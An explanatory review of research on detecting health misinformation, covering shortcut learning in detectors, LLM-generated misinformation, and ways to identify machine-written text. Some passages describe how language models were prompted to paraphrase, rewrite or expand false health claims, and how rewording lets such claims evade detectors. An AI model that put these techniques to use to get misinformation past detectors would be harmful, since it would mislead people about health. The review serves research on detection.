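Yoo and KhudaBukhsh propose training the detector on more harmless comments. A detector trained on five combined datasets flagged 14.3% of the old comments. They labelled the 500 comments it was most confident about as harmless, added them to the training data, and then repeated the step. False alarms fell to 0.2%, and weighted F1 on a combined test rose from 87.7% to 95.2%. About four fifths of that test consisted of YouTube comments from the same channels, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. A simpler version, which added 1,000 random comments from during the pandemic and assumed all of them were harmless, cut false alarms to 3.4%. This version doesn't need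 comments from before a topic emerged, so it might work for cancer myths, which have no starting date.

The evidence on the COVID-19_FNIR dataset is less direct. Sikosana and colleagues' detector classified 99.3% of the dataset's posts correctly, but they suggest that repeated rumour templates make the posts easy to classify. They also warn that the score does not guarantee similar results on other data.

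### Truth over Tricks

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how much detectors depend on shortcuts by reversing them between training and test data. They used four properties that vary within existing datasets: sentiment (positive or negative), style (subjective or neutral), topic, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words. For sentiment, the training set might pair negative wording with false claims and positive wording with true ones, while the test set does the opposite. As a control, the researchers trained the same detector on a random set of equal size.

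One study tested seven detectors on 16 datasets, two of them about COVID-19. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier built on the transformer DeBERTa, with random training listed first and reversed pairing second. COCO contains tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and Pheme contains rumours about breaking news.

| Shortcut | ANTi-Vax | COCO | Pheme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | 96% → 90% | 82% → 66% | 90% → 31% |
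| Style | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 85% → 71% |
| Topic | 100% → 100% | 84% → 82% | 80% → 64% |
| Perplexity | 93% → 87% | 87% → 46% | 83% → 42% |

On Pheme, reversing the sentiment or perplexity cue pushed accuracy below 50%, because the detector kept applying a rule that was now wrong. Accuracy on ANTi-Vax hardly changed, but a stronger cue, such as vocabulary, may have outweighed these four cues, so the result doesn't show that the detector had learned anything about vaccines. Accuracy on COCO jumped from 50% to 100%, probably because the test set was very small.

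Wan and colleagues then made the cues stronger by having Llama 3, a language model, write them into the texts. To counteract the cues, they had the same model rewrite every text as a paraphrase, a factual summary or an emotionally neutral version, both before training and before classification. Without any added cue, the DeBERTa detector averaged 80.2% across the 16 datasets.

| Cue written into the texts | Accuracy with the pairing reversed | With the best version of the remedy |
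|---|---:|---:|
| General rewriting | 11.2% | 36.2% (summary) |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 45.4% (summary) |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 52.5% (paraphrase) |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% (paraphrase) |
| Supposed age of the author | 74.6% | 72.2% (neutral) |
| Supposed gender of the author | 74.0% | 72.8% (neutral) |

Imitating age and gender did little damage because Llama 3 could not do it convincingly. The largest relative gain the paper reports from the remedy, 838%, is one detector's rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. Combining two kinds of rewriting worked better on ANTi-Vax, where accuracy reached 69% to 79% for sentiment, tone and word choice.

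These drops in accuracy are a worst case because the cue matched the label in training and the test reversed that match. When the researchers split the rewritten texts at random, accuracy barely changed, so the misleading pairing in the training data caused the drops, not the rewriting itself. The researchers kept DeBERTa fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

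The scores of prompted language models varied much less, because these models had not been trained on the misleading labels. Llama 3 scored 58.8% normally and never fell below 52.6%. But these were small models from 2024 or earlier, and their normal scores were already low.

The same team also built two datasets in which false sentences differ from true ones only in a fact, for example by naming Thessaloniki as the capital of Greece. The detectors did only slightly better than guessing. A health post that gives the wrong dose in otherwise ordinary language would presumably be just as hard to detect.

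### Other datasets, years and publishers

Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2022) compared 15 transformers on five datasets in *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*. Despite the title, they trained and tested each model on items from the same dataset, split 80/20. Their scores therefore do not measure how well a model transfers from one dataset to another, but they show that no model was best on all five.

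| Dataset | Best model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| CoAID | BART | 0.96 |
| ReCOVery | RoBERTa with extra pre-training on COVID-19 papers | 0.91 |
| COVID19FN | BART | 0.83 |
| COVID-CQ | RoBERTa with extra pre-training on COVID-19 papers | 0.78 |
| CMU-MisCov19 | CT-BERT | 0.58 |

The winning entry on Constraint used CT-BERT, but the same model came last on COVID19FN, with a score of 0.40. Some of the range in scores also comes from differences between the tasks, since CoAID has two labels and CMU-MisCov19 has 17.

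In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) trained CT-BERT on each of nine datasets and tested it on all nine to see how well it carried over to new data. After training on CoAID, it had an F1 of 0.97 on CoAID, 0.79 on a collection of COVID-19 articles, 0.55 on COVID-19 rumours and 0.47 on CMU-MisCov19. Scores were higher where the new texts resembled the training texts.

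One remedy is to group the training posts into clusters and have the detector abstain when its prediction for a new post differs from the label of the nearest cluster. For the detector trained on CoAID, this raised F1 to 0.94 on the articles, 0.68 on the rumours and 0.57 on CMU-MisCov19. People would have to judge the posts it declined to classify, and there could be many on unfamiliar topics.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, separated the effects of time, topic and publisher in a large collection of news from 2017 to 2022. They fine-tuned DeBERTa and measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

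| What was new in the test | Familiar articles | New articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| COVID-19, after training on other news | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The detector's performance did not fall when a new disease arrived, apparently because publishers wrote about it much as they had written about everything else. But each article in this collection is labelled with its publisher's reliability rating, so the result shows that the detector still recognised unreliable publishers, not that it recognised false claims about COVID-19.

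Training on many publishers kept scores on new publishers closer to scores on familiar ones. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher in each reliability category, the average gap grew from 0.1 to 0.5. Health datasets that take their true items from a handful of agencies are closer to the case with one publisher per category.

The detector described in *E-CaTCH* (2025), which combines text with images and groups posts by event, appears to transfer well. After training on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, it correctly classified 87.8% of items in a COVID-19 dataset. Its accuracy was 89.1% when the two datasets were swapped. F1 for the false class would be more convincing than accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every detector will fail on new data.

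### A new disease with few labels

These experiments all test detectors either within COVID-19 or between COVID-19 and general news. None tests whether a detector trained on one disease, such as COVID-19, works on another, such as cancer. Detectors may be less accurate in that case, because Schlicht and colleagues found that COVID-19 datasets differ from those on other health topics in both wording and emotion.

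When a new disease appears, developers have very few labelled examples. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, Kolluri (2022) gathered 225 rated claims for *PoxVerifi* and trained a BERT detector on them. It was 96% accurate in cross-validation, where each part of the data serves as the test set in turn. Only 55 of the claims were false, so a program that flagged none would have been right 76% of the time. Sikosana and colleagues' detector was right on 80% of actual tweets about mpox, which are messier than a curated list of claims.

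Another option is to adapt an older detector. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Domain Adaptation for Early Misinformation Detection*, started with data from before the pandemic and adapted their detector to CoAID, Constraint and ANTi-Vax:

1. The older detector guesses labels for the new posts.
2. A correction adjusts the guesses, because the share of false posts may have changed.
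3. The program keeps only the confident guesses and retrains on old and new posts together. During retraining, it pulls the representations of posts with the same label closer together and pushes the others apart.

Balanced accuracy, the mean recall across the two classes, averaged 11.5% higher than with rival methods. The training posts from the new disease need no labels, but the correction step uses a labelled validation set, so somebody still has to check some posts first.

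A language model can also classify messages using a few examples in its prompt. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) tested this on Portuguese WhatsApp messages about vaccines. Two open-weight models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.74, similar to the best classical classifiers. The models had 8 billion and 685 billion parameters, so size made little difference between them.

### Posts that the text alone cannot settle

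When someone posts "This worked for my dad" under a photo of a pill bottle, the words contain no claim that a text classifier could assess, even with more training data.

In a study by Thibault and colleagues, experts found at least half of short claims impossible to judge without further evidence. Even with a web search, more than a quarter of the claims in most of the datasets, including CoAID, remained impossible to judge. One of their examples is a claim that "the senator" said something, without naming the senator. Paragraphs were easier to judge because they contain more context. The researchers suggest supplying the date, the author and the surrounding text, which for a social media post would include the thread and any image. This should help, but they did not test how much.

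Irony causes a different error. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled satirical publishers as unreliable, but their detector typically flagged only 7% of articles from left-leaning satirical sites and 14% from right-leaning ones as unreliable. Sarcasm in a one-line post is probably even harder to detect, because the detector has less text to analyse. Better labels would not fully solve this, because researchers disagree about whether satire counts as misinformation.

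Detectors can also easily mistake a correction for the rumour it quotes. One remedy is to train the detector to recognise the author's position on the claim. The COVID-CQ dataset labels tweets as for, against or neutral about a drug treatment. The best of the 15 transformers that Wahle and colleagues compared reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on it, so a detector that relied on such predictions would still confuse some corrections with rumours.

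### Deliberate rewording

People who want to avoid detection can reword a claim without changing its meaning. Research reviewed by Verhoeven and colleagues found that misinformation classifiers are easily misled by such changes, and one study found larger language models more vulnerable than smaller ones. In some experiments, training detectors on altered examples made them more robust.

How much accuracy a detector loses depends heavily on its training data. In tests by Wan and colleagues, changing a text's tone or word choice cut average accuracy from 80% to between 6% and 7% when the detector had learned to associate the new style with the opposite label. When the true and the false training texts each included both styles, accuracy fell only slightly. A language model did the rewording, so the results are only a rough guide to what a determined person could achieve.

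## What happens to detectors when a language model writes the misinformation?

In the tests described here, trained detectors caught from 4% to almost 100% of the misinformation written by language models. Most of this variation comes from the training data, particularly whether machine-written text appeared among the true examples, the false ones, both or neither.

### Paraphrase, rewriting and invention

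Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, wrote prompts for the different ways someone might use a model to produce misinformation. The paraphrase prompt asks for the same content in other words. The rewriting prompt asks for a more convincing version in a "serious, calm and informative" style. To have the model invent misinformation, they gave it a misleading sentence to expand into a news story, or just asked for misinformation on some subject. The table gives made-up examples of what each prompt might do to the herb seller's post.

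| Version | Text | What changes for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Thistle-root tea DISSOLVES tumours in 30 days!! Order now" | |
| Paraphrase | "Drink thistle-root tea and your tumours will be gone in a month! Get yours today" | Individual words, but hardly the tone |
| Rewriting | "Patients who drink thistle-root tea daily may find that their tumours resolve within 30 days." | Capitals, exclamation marks and sales talk disappear |
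| Invention | "Doctors at a university hospital reported on Tuesday that thistle-root extract had cleared tumours in 41 of 60 patients." | A source, figures and other details appear |

When a language model paraphrases misinformation, it mostly affects detectors that rely on particular words, because rewriting removes the features that researchers count by hand, such as urgency words. A model that invents misinformation can also add signs of sourcing, which count in a text's favor when detectors use those features. If the claim is new, there is also no earlier fact-check to compare it with.

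The second technique now has its own research literature. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that keep a claim's deceptive meaning but change its style, sentiment or signs of credibility until a detector no longer flags it.

In 2023, it was easier to get ChatGPT to reword or expand existing misinformation than to write it from scratch. Chen and Shu tried each prompt 100 times. ChatGPT complied 5 times when asked for unspecified misinformation and 9 times when the prompt named a subject and type, but it complied every time when asked to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a false text. Those prompts never mention misinformation, so ChatGPT would have had to detect the falsehood itself in order to refuse.

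### How people judge machine-written claims

People are a useful comparison with detectors because they have no training set that could link machine-like style to falsehood. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge tweets from a set of 220. Twitter users wrote half of the tweets, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the rest. Eight of the eleven topics concerned health, including vaccines and autism, masks, and homeopathy for cancer.

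| Tweets judged correctly | Written by a Twitter user | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| False tweets | 92% | 89% |
| True tweets | 72% | 84% |

GPT-3's false tweets fooled people slightly more often than human-written ones did. Its true tweets were also easier to recognise as true, and that difference was four times as large. The researchers suggest that GPT-3's text was more readable, which would help with both kinds of tweet. GPT-3's false tweets came only from the 80 of 102 requests it complied with.

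The participants could not tell the human tweets from GPT-3's. They attributed 63% of each to a human.

Participants scored much lower in Chen and Shu's study, which showed ten people false political news. They recognised 40.7% of the human-written items as false, 38.4% of ChatGPT's paraphrases, 24.2% of its rewritten versions and 21.4% of the stories it had expanded from a few sentences. Readers of a tweet about vaccines and autism have probably seen the claim before, but few people can judge an unfamiliar political story from its text. The test contained no true items, so a participant who called everything false would have scored 100%.

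Studies of more recent models have found similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and Kappes (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found that participants could not reliably distinguish human-written news from the output of any of six language models. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly judged 75.1% of machine-written fake items and 65.8% of machine-written legitimate ones. As with GPT-3's tweets, they had more trouble with the true material.

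### Detectors that had never trained on machine-written text

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) carried out an early test on COVID-19 in *Synthetic Lies*. They sorted 12,408 false items from Constraint, COVID-19_FNIR and a collection of rumours into five topics and chose the 50 most typical items in each. They reduced each chosen item to its story, its purpose and any evidence it cited. GPT-3 then wrote one news story and one post from each of the 250 summaries. In one prompt, they requested instructions on killing the virus with boiling water, "according to a research study".

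GPT-3's texts used 89% less informal language than the originals and 48% more words associated with reasoning, such as words for causes and tentative conclusions. GPT-3 added details, often names and affiliations, in 339 of the 500 texts. Its news stories also cited credible sources more often than the human-written ones did. A detector that treats "according to a study" as a sign of reliability would do worse on these texts. But GPT-3 also used 39% more emotional words, which many detectors treat as a warning sign.

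Zhou and colleagues then ran the CT-BERT detector that had won the Constraint competition. It caught 498 of 500 human-written items and 473 of 500 written by GPT-3. Of the 27 GPT-3 items it missed, 21 named an authority such as a government or the World Health Organization, and 13 mixed true statements with false ones.

The test contained no true texts, so the recall of 94.6% doesn't show how often the detector would wrongly flag them. It may flag many, because Bang and colleagues found that a similar detector trained on Constraint flagged about 80% of the true tweets in another collection. The labels are also uncertain. One of GPT-3's posts, written from a claim that sunshine and hot drinks neutralise the virus, presents the claim as misinformation and recommends masks and hand-washing. The post does repeat that only high-risk groups are in mortal danger, but a detector that let it pass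 would be making only a small mistake.

Chen and Shu tested language models prompted without labelled examples. They sampled 86 false COVID-19 items from CoAID and had ChatGPT produce the machine-written versions. The table gives the share of items that each model recognised as false when told to reason step by step.

| Detector | Human-written | Paraphrased | Rewritten | Expanded from opening sentences |
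|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 41.1% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 23.3% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 17.4% | 16.3% | 5.8% | 9.3% |

Each item counts for 1.2 percentage points here, so paraphrasing made no real difference to GPT-4's detection rate. Rewriting lowered that rate by about 8 points and expansion by 28. The smaller Llama model caught more of the paraphrased and rewritten items than of the originals, so these effects were not consistent across models.

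Chen and Shu conclude that machine-written misinformation can be harder to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. That description fits the rewritten items but is less convincing for the expanded ones, because ChatGPT saw only the opening sentences and had to make up the rest. The new article may lack the false detail that made the original detectable, or even the falsehood itself. To show that the meaning had survived, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the texts, which mostly overlapped, but such representations capture a text's subject better than its position on a claim. This test had no true items either.

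Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, studied paraphrase alone. They reworded both the true and the false texts in a COVID-19 dataset with GPT, Llama and Pegasus (an older paraphrasing model), then ran the same 17 detectors on the original and reworded versions. Every detector did worse on the reworded versions, whichever model produced them.

| Detector | Original (F1) | GPT | Llama | Pegasus |
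|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| TF-IDF and SVM | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.864 |

Paraphrasing with GPT lowered the detectors' scores slightly and paraphrasing with Pegasus lowered them more, so the more capable generator did not cause the larger drop. BERT's scores fell almost as much as those of detectors based on word counts. Das and Dodge suspect that the cause is changes in sentiment, which they found even in paraphrases that an automatic measure rated as very close to the original. They interpret the results as a failure to detect fake news, but their scores combine both classes, so the detectors may equally have flagged more of the true items as fake. On a second dataset, of political statements with six grades of truth, paraphrasing had no consistent effect, but the detectors were right only about a quarter of the time even before paraphrasing.

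### Why other detectors find machine-written fakes easier

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite result for celebrity news in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They repeatedly gave ChatGPT the title and description of an existing fake article and asked it to fabricate a new one. They then trained ten transformer detectors on true articles by people and equal numbers of fake articles by people and by ChatGPT. The detectors caught 98% to 100% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones.

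However, the same detectors did much worse on true articles paraphrased by ChatGPT than on true articles in their original wording. All the machine-written text in the training data was false, so the detectors had learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood. Careful prompting did not hide that style, and the detectors still detected almost all the resulting fakes. Those fakes scored 71.8% against human-written ones on a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, compared with 1.2% for fakes produced by simply asking for a fake article with a title.

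Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, confirmed this by changing the mix of training articles. They used the same celebrity news, with both true and false articles written by people and by ChatGPT (ChatGPT paraphrased human-written articles to produce the true ones). In one experiment, half of the true training articles were machine-written and all of the false ones were human-written. The detector, a large RoBERTa model, caught 79.93% of human-written fakes but only 20.44% of machine-written ones.

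A small example shows why. Suppose the training set has 200 articles:

| | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 50 | 50 |
| False | 100 | 0 |

A detector that used only authorship could label every machine-written article true and every human-written one false. It would classify 150 of the 200 articles correctly (75%) without assessing any of their claims. On new articles, it would catch every human-written fake but no machine-written ones. The actual detector largely followed this rule.

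Other training mixes had equally large effects. When half of the true training articles and all of the false ones were machine-written, the detector caught 26.19% of human-written fakes. When all the true articles were machine-written and all the false ones human-written, it caught 4.41% of machine-written fakes. Replacing a third of the false training articles with machine-written ones raised that figure to 98.04%. A detector trained only on human-written articles could not learn to link authorship with truth, and it classified machine-written articles almost as well as human-written ones.

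Put side by side, the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Test | Machine-written text in training | Human-written fakes caught | Machine-written fakes caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zhou and colleagues, COVID-19, CT-BERT | None | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| Chen and Shu, CoAID, GPT-4 with reasoning | No training on labelled items | 81.0% | 52.7% to 82.2% |
| Su, Zhuo and colleagues, celebrity news, RoBERTa | Only in the false class | 78.0% | 99.9% |
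| Su, Cardie and Nakov, celebrity news, RoBERTa | Only in the true class | 79.9% | 20.4% |

The two extreme results come from detectors that could use authorship as a shortcut. For detectors that couldn't, the losses were smaller and depended on the prompt, with little or no loss for a paraphrase, more for a calm rewrite and the most for a story with new material. The losses also depended on the generator, as the Pegasus results show. These factors don't fully explain why the celebrity-news detectors tended to catch machine-written fakes more easily than human-written ones, even after training only on human text, while CT-BERT was slightly worse at catching GPT-3's. The two tests differ in subject, generator and length of text, so it is impossible to say which of these is responsible.

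None of these studies repeated the four-way experiment on health news, but at least one health dataset, Med-MMHL, has the same imbalance because all its machine-written articles are false. A detector that only recognised ChatGPT's style would catch 82% of the dataset's false articles with no false alarms.

One remedy is to train detectors on machine-written text in both the true and fake classes. Su, Zhuo and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to the training data, which narrowed the gap in detector performance between human-written and machine-written news. Su, Cardie and Nakov prefer training on human-written text alone if the detector will see familiar subjects, and on true and fake articles by both humans and machines if it won't. They tested unfamiliar subjects by training on celebrity news and testing on political news. The large RoBERTa model's accuracy on human-written fakes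 fell by 16 points after human-only training and by 6 points after mixed training. Its accuracy on true human-written articles fell by 52 points after human-only training and by 44 after mixed training, so mixed training was still far from solving the problem of new subjects.

### MM-Health

The largest of these tests on health news uses MM-Health, a 2025 dataset. To build it, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize human-written articles, then had five other models write new articles from the summaries. The originals are 4,650 reliable and 1,126 unreliable articles from four older collections, mostly about COVID-19. The five models are open-weight and have 7 to 9 billion parameters; they include Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Five image models altered the original pictures. If any model refused or returned nothing, the researchers dropped the article from the whole set, and five people then removed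 poor-quality results.

The machine-written versions lose some of the differences between reliable and unreliable articles. Reliable human-written articles average 844 words and unreliable ones 652, but the machine-written versions average 463 and 451, so length is no longer much of a clue. Reliable articles have about 1.5 images and unreliable ones about 8, whether a person or a model wrote the text, so the number of images is still useful.

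In the reliability task, GPT-4o and four smaller models labelled articles as reliable or unreliable without any training on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues report misleading macro-F1 scores because they calculated them separately for the reliable and the unreliable articles. On text alone, GPT-4o labelled more than 99% of the reliable human-written articles correctly, but its score was 0.499, which could be mistaken for guessing.

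To see why, take a group that contains only unreliable articles and let r be the share that the model flags, which is its recall. Every flag is correct, so precision is 1. No article in the group is reliable, so F1 for that class is 0. If macro-F1 averages the two classes, then:

F1 for unreliable = 2r / (1 + r)

macro-F1 = (2r / (1 + r) + 0) / 2 = r / (1 + r)

r = macro-F1 / (1 − macro-F1)

GPT-4o correctly identified about 50% of unreliable articles written by humans and about 22% of those written by machines. These recall figures are calculated from its macro-F1 scores on unreliable articles, which were 0.334 for human-written text (0.334 / 0.666) and 0.183 for machine-written text (0.183 / 0.817).

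The same formula applies to a group of reliable articles, where r is the share the model labels reliable, so the score cannot exceed 0.5 if the model makes at least one mistake. If it makes none, the unreliable class appears in neither the labels nor the answers, so common software leaves it out of the average and the score jumps to 1.000. Many of the published scores for reliable articles are either about 0.499 or exactly 1.000, which supports this reading. The results for text without examples, converted in this way, are as follows.

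| Model | Recall, human-written unreliable articles | Recall, machine-written unreliable articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19% | 2% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 8% | 1% |

All five models classified nearly every article as reliable, especially the machine-written ones. Giving GPT-4o the images as well as the text raised its recall of unreliable articles to about 59% for human-written and 46% for machine-written ones. With text alone, adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised Llama's recall to 60% for human-written and 31% for machine-written articles, but it then also flagged about 23% of the reliable machine-written articles.

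Each new article keeps its original's label even if it no longer contains the falsehood, so these results don't establish that language models make health misinformation much harder to spot. If the original claimed that garlic prevents COVID-19, the summary might say only that the article discusses garlic and COVID-19, and a model could turn that into a sensible piece explaining that there is no good evidence. GPT-4o would be right not to flag that piece, even though it would still be labelled as misinformation.

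Zhang and colleagues checked that the new articles resemble the originals. The average similarity is 0.76 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical, and a few articles score much lower. These scores are weak evidence that the new articles kept the false claims, since an article that promotes a garlic cure and one that debunks it would also be similar. The researchers do not report checking the articles claim by claim.

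Some generated articles may have lost their original falsehood, which could explain the whole drop in GPT-4o's recall from 50% to 22%. If 45% of the articles kept the falsehood, and GPT-4o flagged half of those and none of the others, its recall would be about 22%. Some labels were also doubtful from the start, because ReCOVery, one of the four sources, rates publishers rather than individual articles. Until someone compares a sample of the generated articles with the original claims, the drop is weak evidence that machine-written falsehoods are harder to detect.

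In the authorship task, the same models classified articles as written by a human, an AI or both. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on reliable text was 0.316 for human-written and 0.093 for machine-written articles. These figures have the same flaw and are harder to convert, because it is unclear whether each average covers two classes or three. Either way, GPT-4o recognised only about 10% to 16% of the machine-written articles. Llama 3.2 Vision, by contrast, rarely identified a human author. Text by Gemma 2 was the easiest to recognise and text by Qwen 2.5 the hardest.

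### Tests with newer models

All these detector tests used generators from 2024 or earlier, and current models write far better. In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how AI-generated health misinformation is produced, spread and countered. They found only 15 empirical studies from January 2023 to August 2025, and concluded that existing detection systems perform poorly on this kind of misinformation.

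*JailNewsBench* (2026), which covers general news, tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 could tell fake articles they had written from the factual originals. Their F1 scores were 65% to 68%. If there were equal numbers of fake and factual articles, calling every article fake would give an F1 of 67% for the fake class.

For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 5,880 misleading articles on health and five other subjects. Some articles were invented, and others were distorted versions of factual articles. The researchers rated how much work each article would give a fact-checker, but did not run trained detectors on them. They found that having an AI agent check an article cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. Some articles attributed their claims to real institutions, and the agent could not determine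 whether those claims were true without consulting an expert or seeing unpublished data. A detector that reads only the text has even less information for judging such claims.

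## Can a detector tell that health text was machine-written, and does that help?

Software can often recognise a long, unedited passage by a language model, but it misses most short ones and is unreliable when a person and a model wrote the text together. Authorship is also weak evidence of whether a text is true, because people use the same models to write accurate health advice.

### Four ways to identify machine-written text

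A trained classifier learns from texts labelled as human-written or machine-written, much as a misinformation detector learns from true and false posts. A predictability detector uses a language model to measure how predictable each word in a text is. Both can be run on any text, whereas watermarks and signed records of origin work only if somebody adds them when the text is produced.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one scheme, the green list, the software uses the preceding word to split the vocabulary randomly into green and red halves, then makes the model more likely to choose green words. A program with the key counts the green words. Ordinary text should be about half green, so 130 or more green words out of 200 would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 50,000 texts. In a 20-word post, the same proportion (13 or more green words) would occur by chance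 13% of the time.

A signed record is a cryptographically signed statement of who or what produced a text. Anyone can check that the text still matches the record, but copying the words into a new post does not copy the record. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and suggest signed records that verify human origin.

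| Method | Needs from the text | Needs from the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | A few hundred words, similar to the training texts | Nothing, but sample output from the model helps |
| Predictability | A long passage | Nothing, if another model can supply the probabilities |
| Watermark | Enough words that nobody has changed | The watermark itself, and usually the key |
| Signed record | The record, still attached | A signature from the writing tool or the publisher |

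### Scoring one sentence

The sentence "Wash your hands with soap and water" serves as an example. The probabilities here are invented, and real models often split words into smaller pieces called tokens.

1. The detector gives a language model the first word and records the probability the model assigns to the actual next word. It repeats this for every later word.
2. It takes the negative logarithm of each probability, so a surprising word gets a high number.
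3. It averages these numbers.
4. It compares the average with a threshold set on text known to be human-written.

| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| your | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| hands | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| with | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| soap | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| and | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| water | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.39. If only 5% of human-written health advice scored below 1.0, a detector could use 1.0 as its threshold. It would then flag the sentence as machine-written, although any nurse might have written it. Replacing "water" with "bleach", which has a probability of 0.001, raises the average to 1.53, so the detector would classify the dangerous version as human-written.

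Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, call this average "entropy". Raising e to that power gives perplexity, the more common measure. In their Czech data, text by GPT-4o had an average entropy of 2.14, and the human-written news, magazines and books it imitated averaged 3.30. But thesis abstracts that students wrote before ChatGPT existed averaged 2.34, so a threshold halfway between the first two groups would wrongly flag most of the abstracts. Standard medical advice is also formulaic, so it may well be wrongly flagged too.

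Binoculars, a newer predictability detector, is designed to correct for this. It divides a passage's perplexity by an estimate of how unpredictable the passage should be, calculated from the predictions of two related models.

### Machine-written articles on news sites

Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, used a classifier to measure how much machine-written text appeared on news sites around the release of ChatGPT. They built the classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa on 33,446 human-written and 52,055 machine-written articles. The machine-written articles came from 19 models, of which GPT-3.5 was the most recent, and included versions that another program had paraphrased or partly rewritten. Because predictions for short texts are unreliable, the researchers left out texts under 1,000 characters (about 140 words), a cutoff that would exclude most social media posts.

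At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 human-written articles from 2015. Raising the threshold to 0.98 cut this to 1%, but the share of ChatGPT-rewritten articles it caught fell from 82% to 64%. Hanley and Durumeric then ran it on 15.46 million English articles that 3,074 sites published between January 2022 and the start of May 2023.

| Sites | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, May 2023 | Immediate jump after ChatGPT's release |
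|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,059 misinformation sites | 0.39% | 2.22% | 0.50 points |
| 2,015 mainstream sites | 0.88% | 1.39% | 0.04 points (not significant) |

The last column gives the increase beyond what the earlier trend predicted. Among mainstream sites, only the less popular ones had a clear jump. Many of the flagged mainstream articles were business stories, and some large news organisations had been automating market reports for years. On misinformation sites, the odds that an article was about health were about twice as high for machine-written articles as for human-written ones.

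The upward trend is more reliable than the monthly percentages. The 0.39% for January 2022 is below the classifier's false-alarm rate, so every article flagged that month could have been written by a person. If they all were, and the classifier caught 64% of machine-written articles throughout, the true share on misinformation sites in May 2023 would be (2.22 − 0.39) / (63.9 − 0.39), or about 2.9%. The reported 474% relative increase depends heavily on the small January 2022 figure.

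Hanley and Durumeric did not try to detect machine-written articles that people had edited heavily. Their site lists also predate ChatGPT's spread, so the lists probably omit new sites built around it. Because the misinformation label applies to whole sites, the study doesn't show how many of the machine-written health articles were false.

### How much text is machine-written now?

The share on the web as a whole has since grown well beyond 2%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites, where many health agencies and universities publish.

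*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages only in English, using the same web archive and the same main detector, the open version of a classifier called Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors and excluded pages with little text, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged. A threefold gap between similar studies is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

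Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in *JAMA Network Open* as of March 2025. Before generative AI became popular, the monthly figure was between 0% and 2.2%. The detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors disclosed using a language model, though some of those authors may have used it for light editing. None of these studies measured health posts on social networks, which are usually much shorter.

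### Short posts

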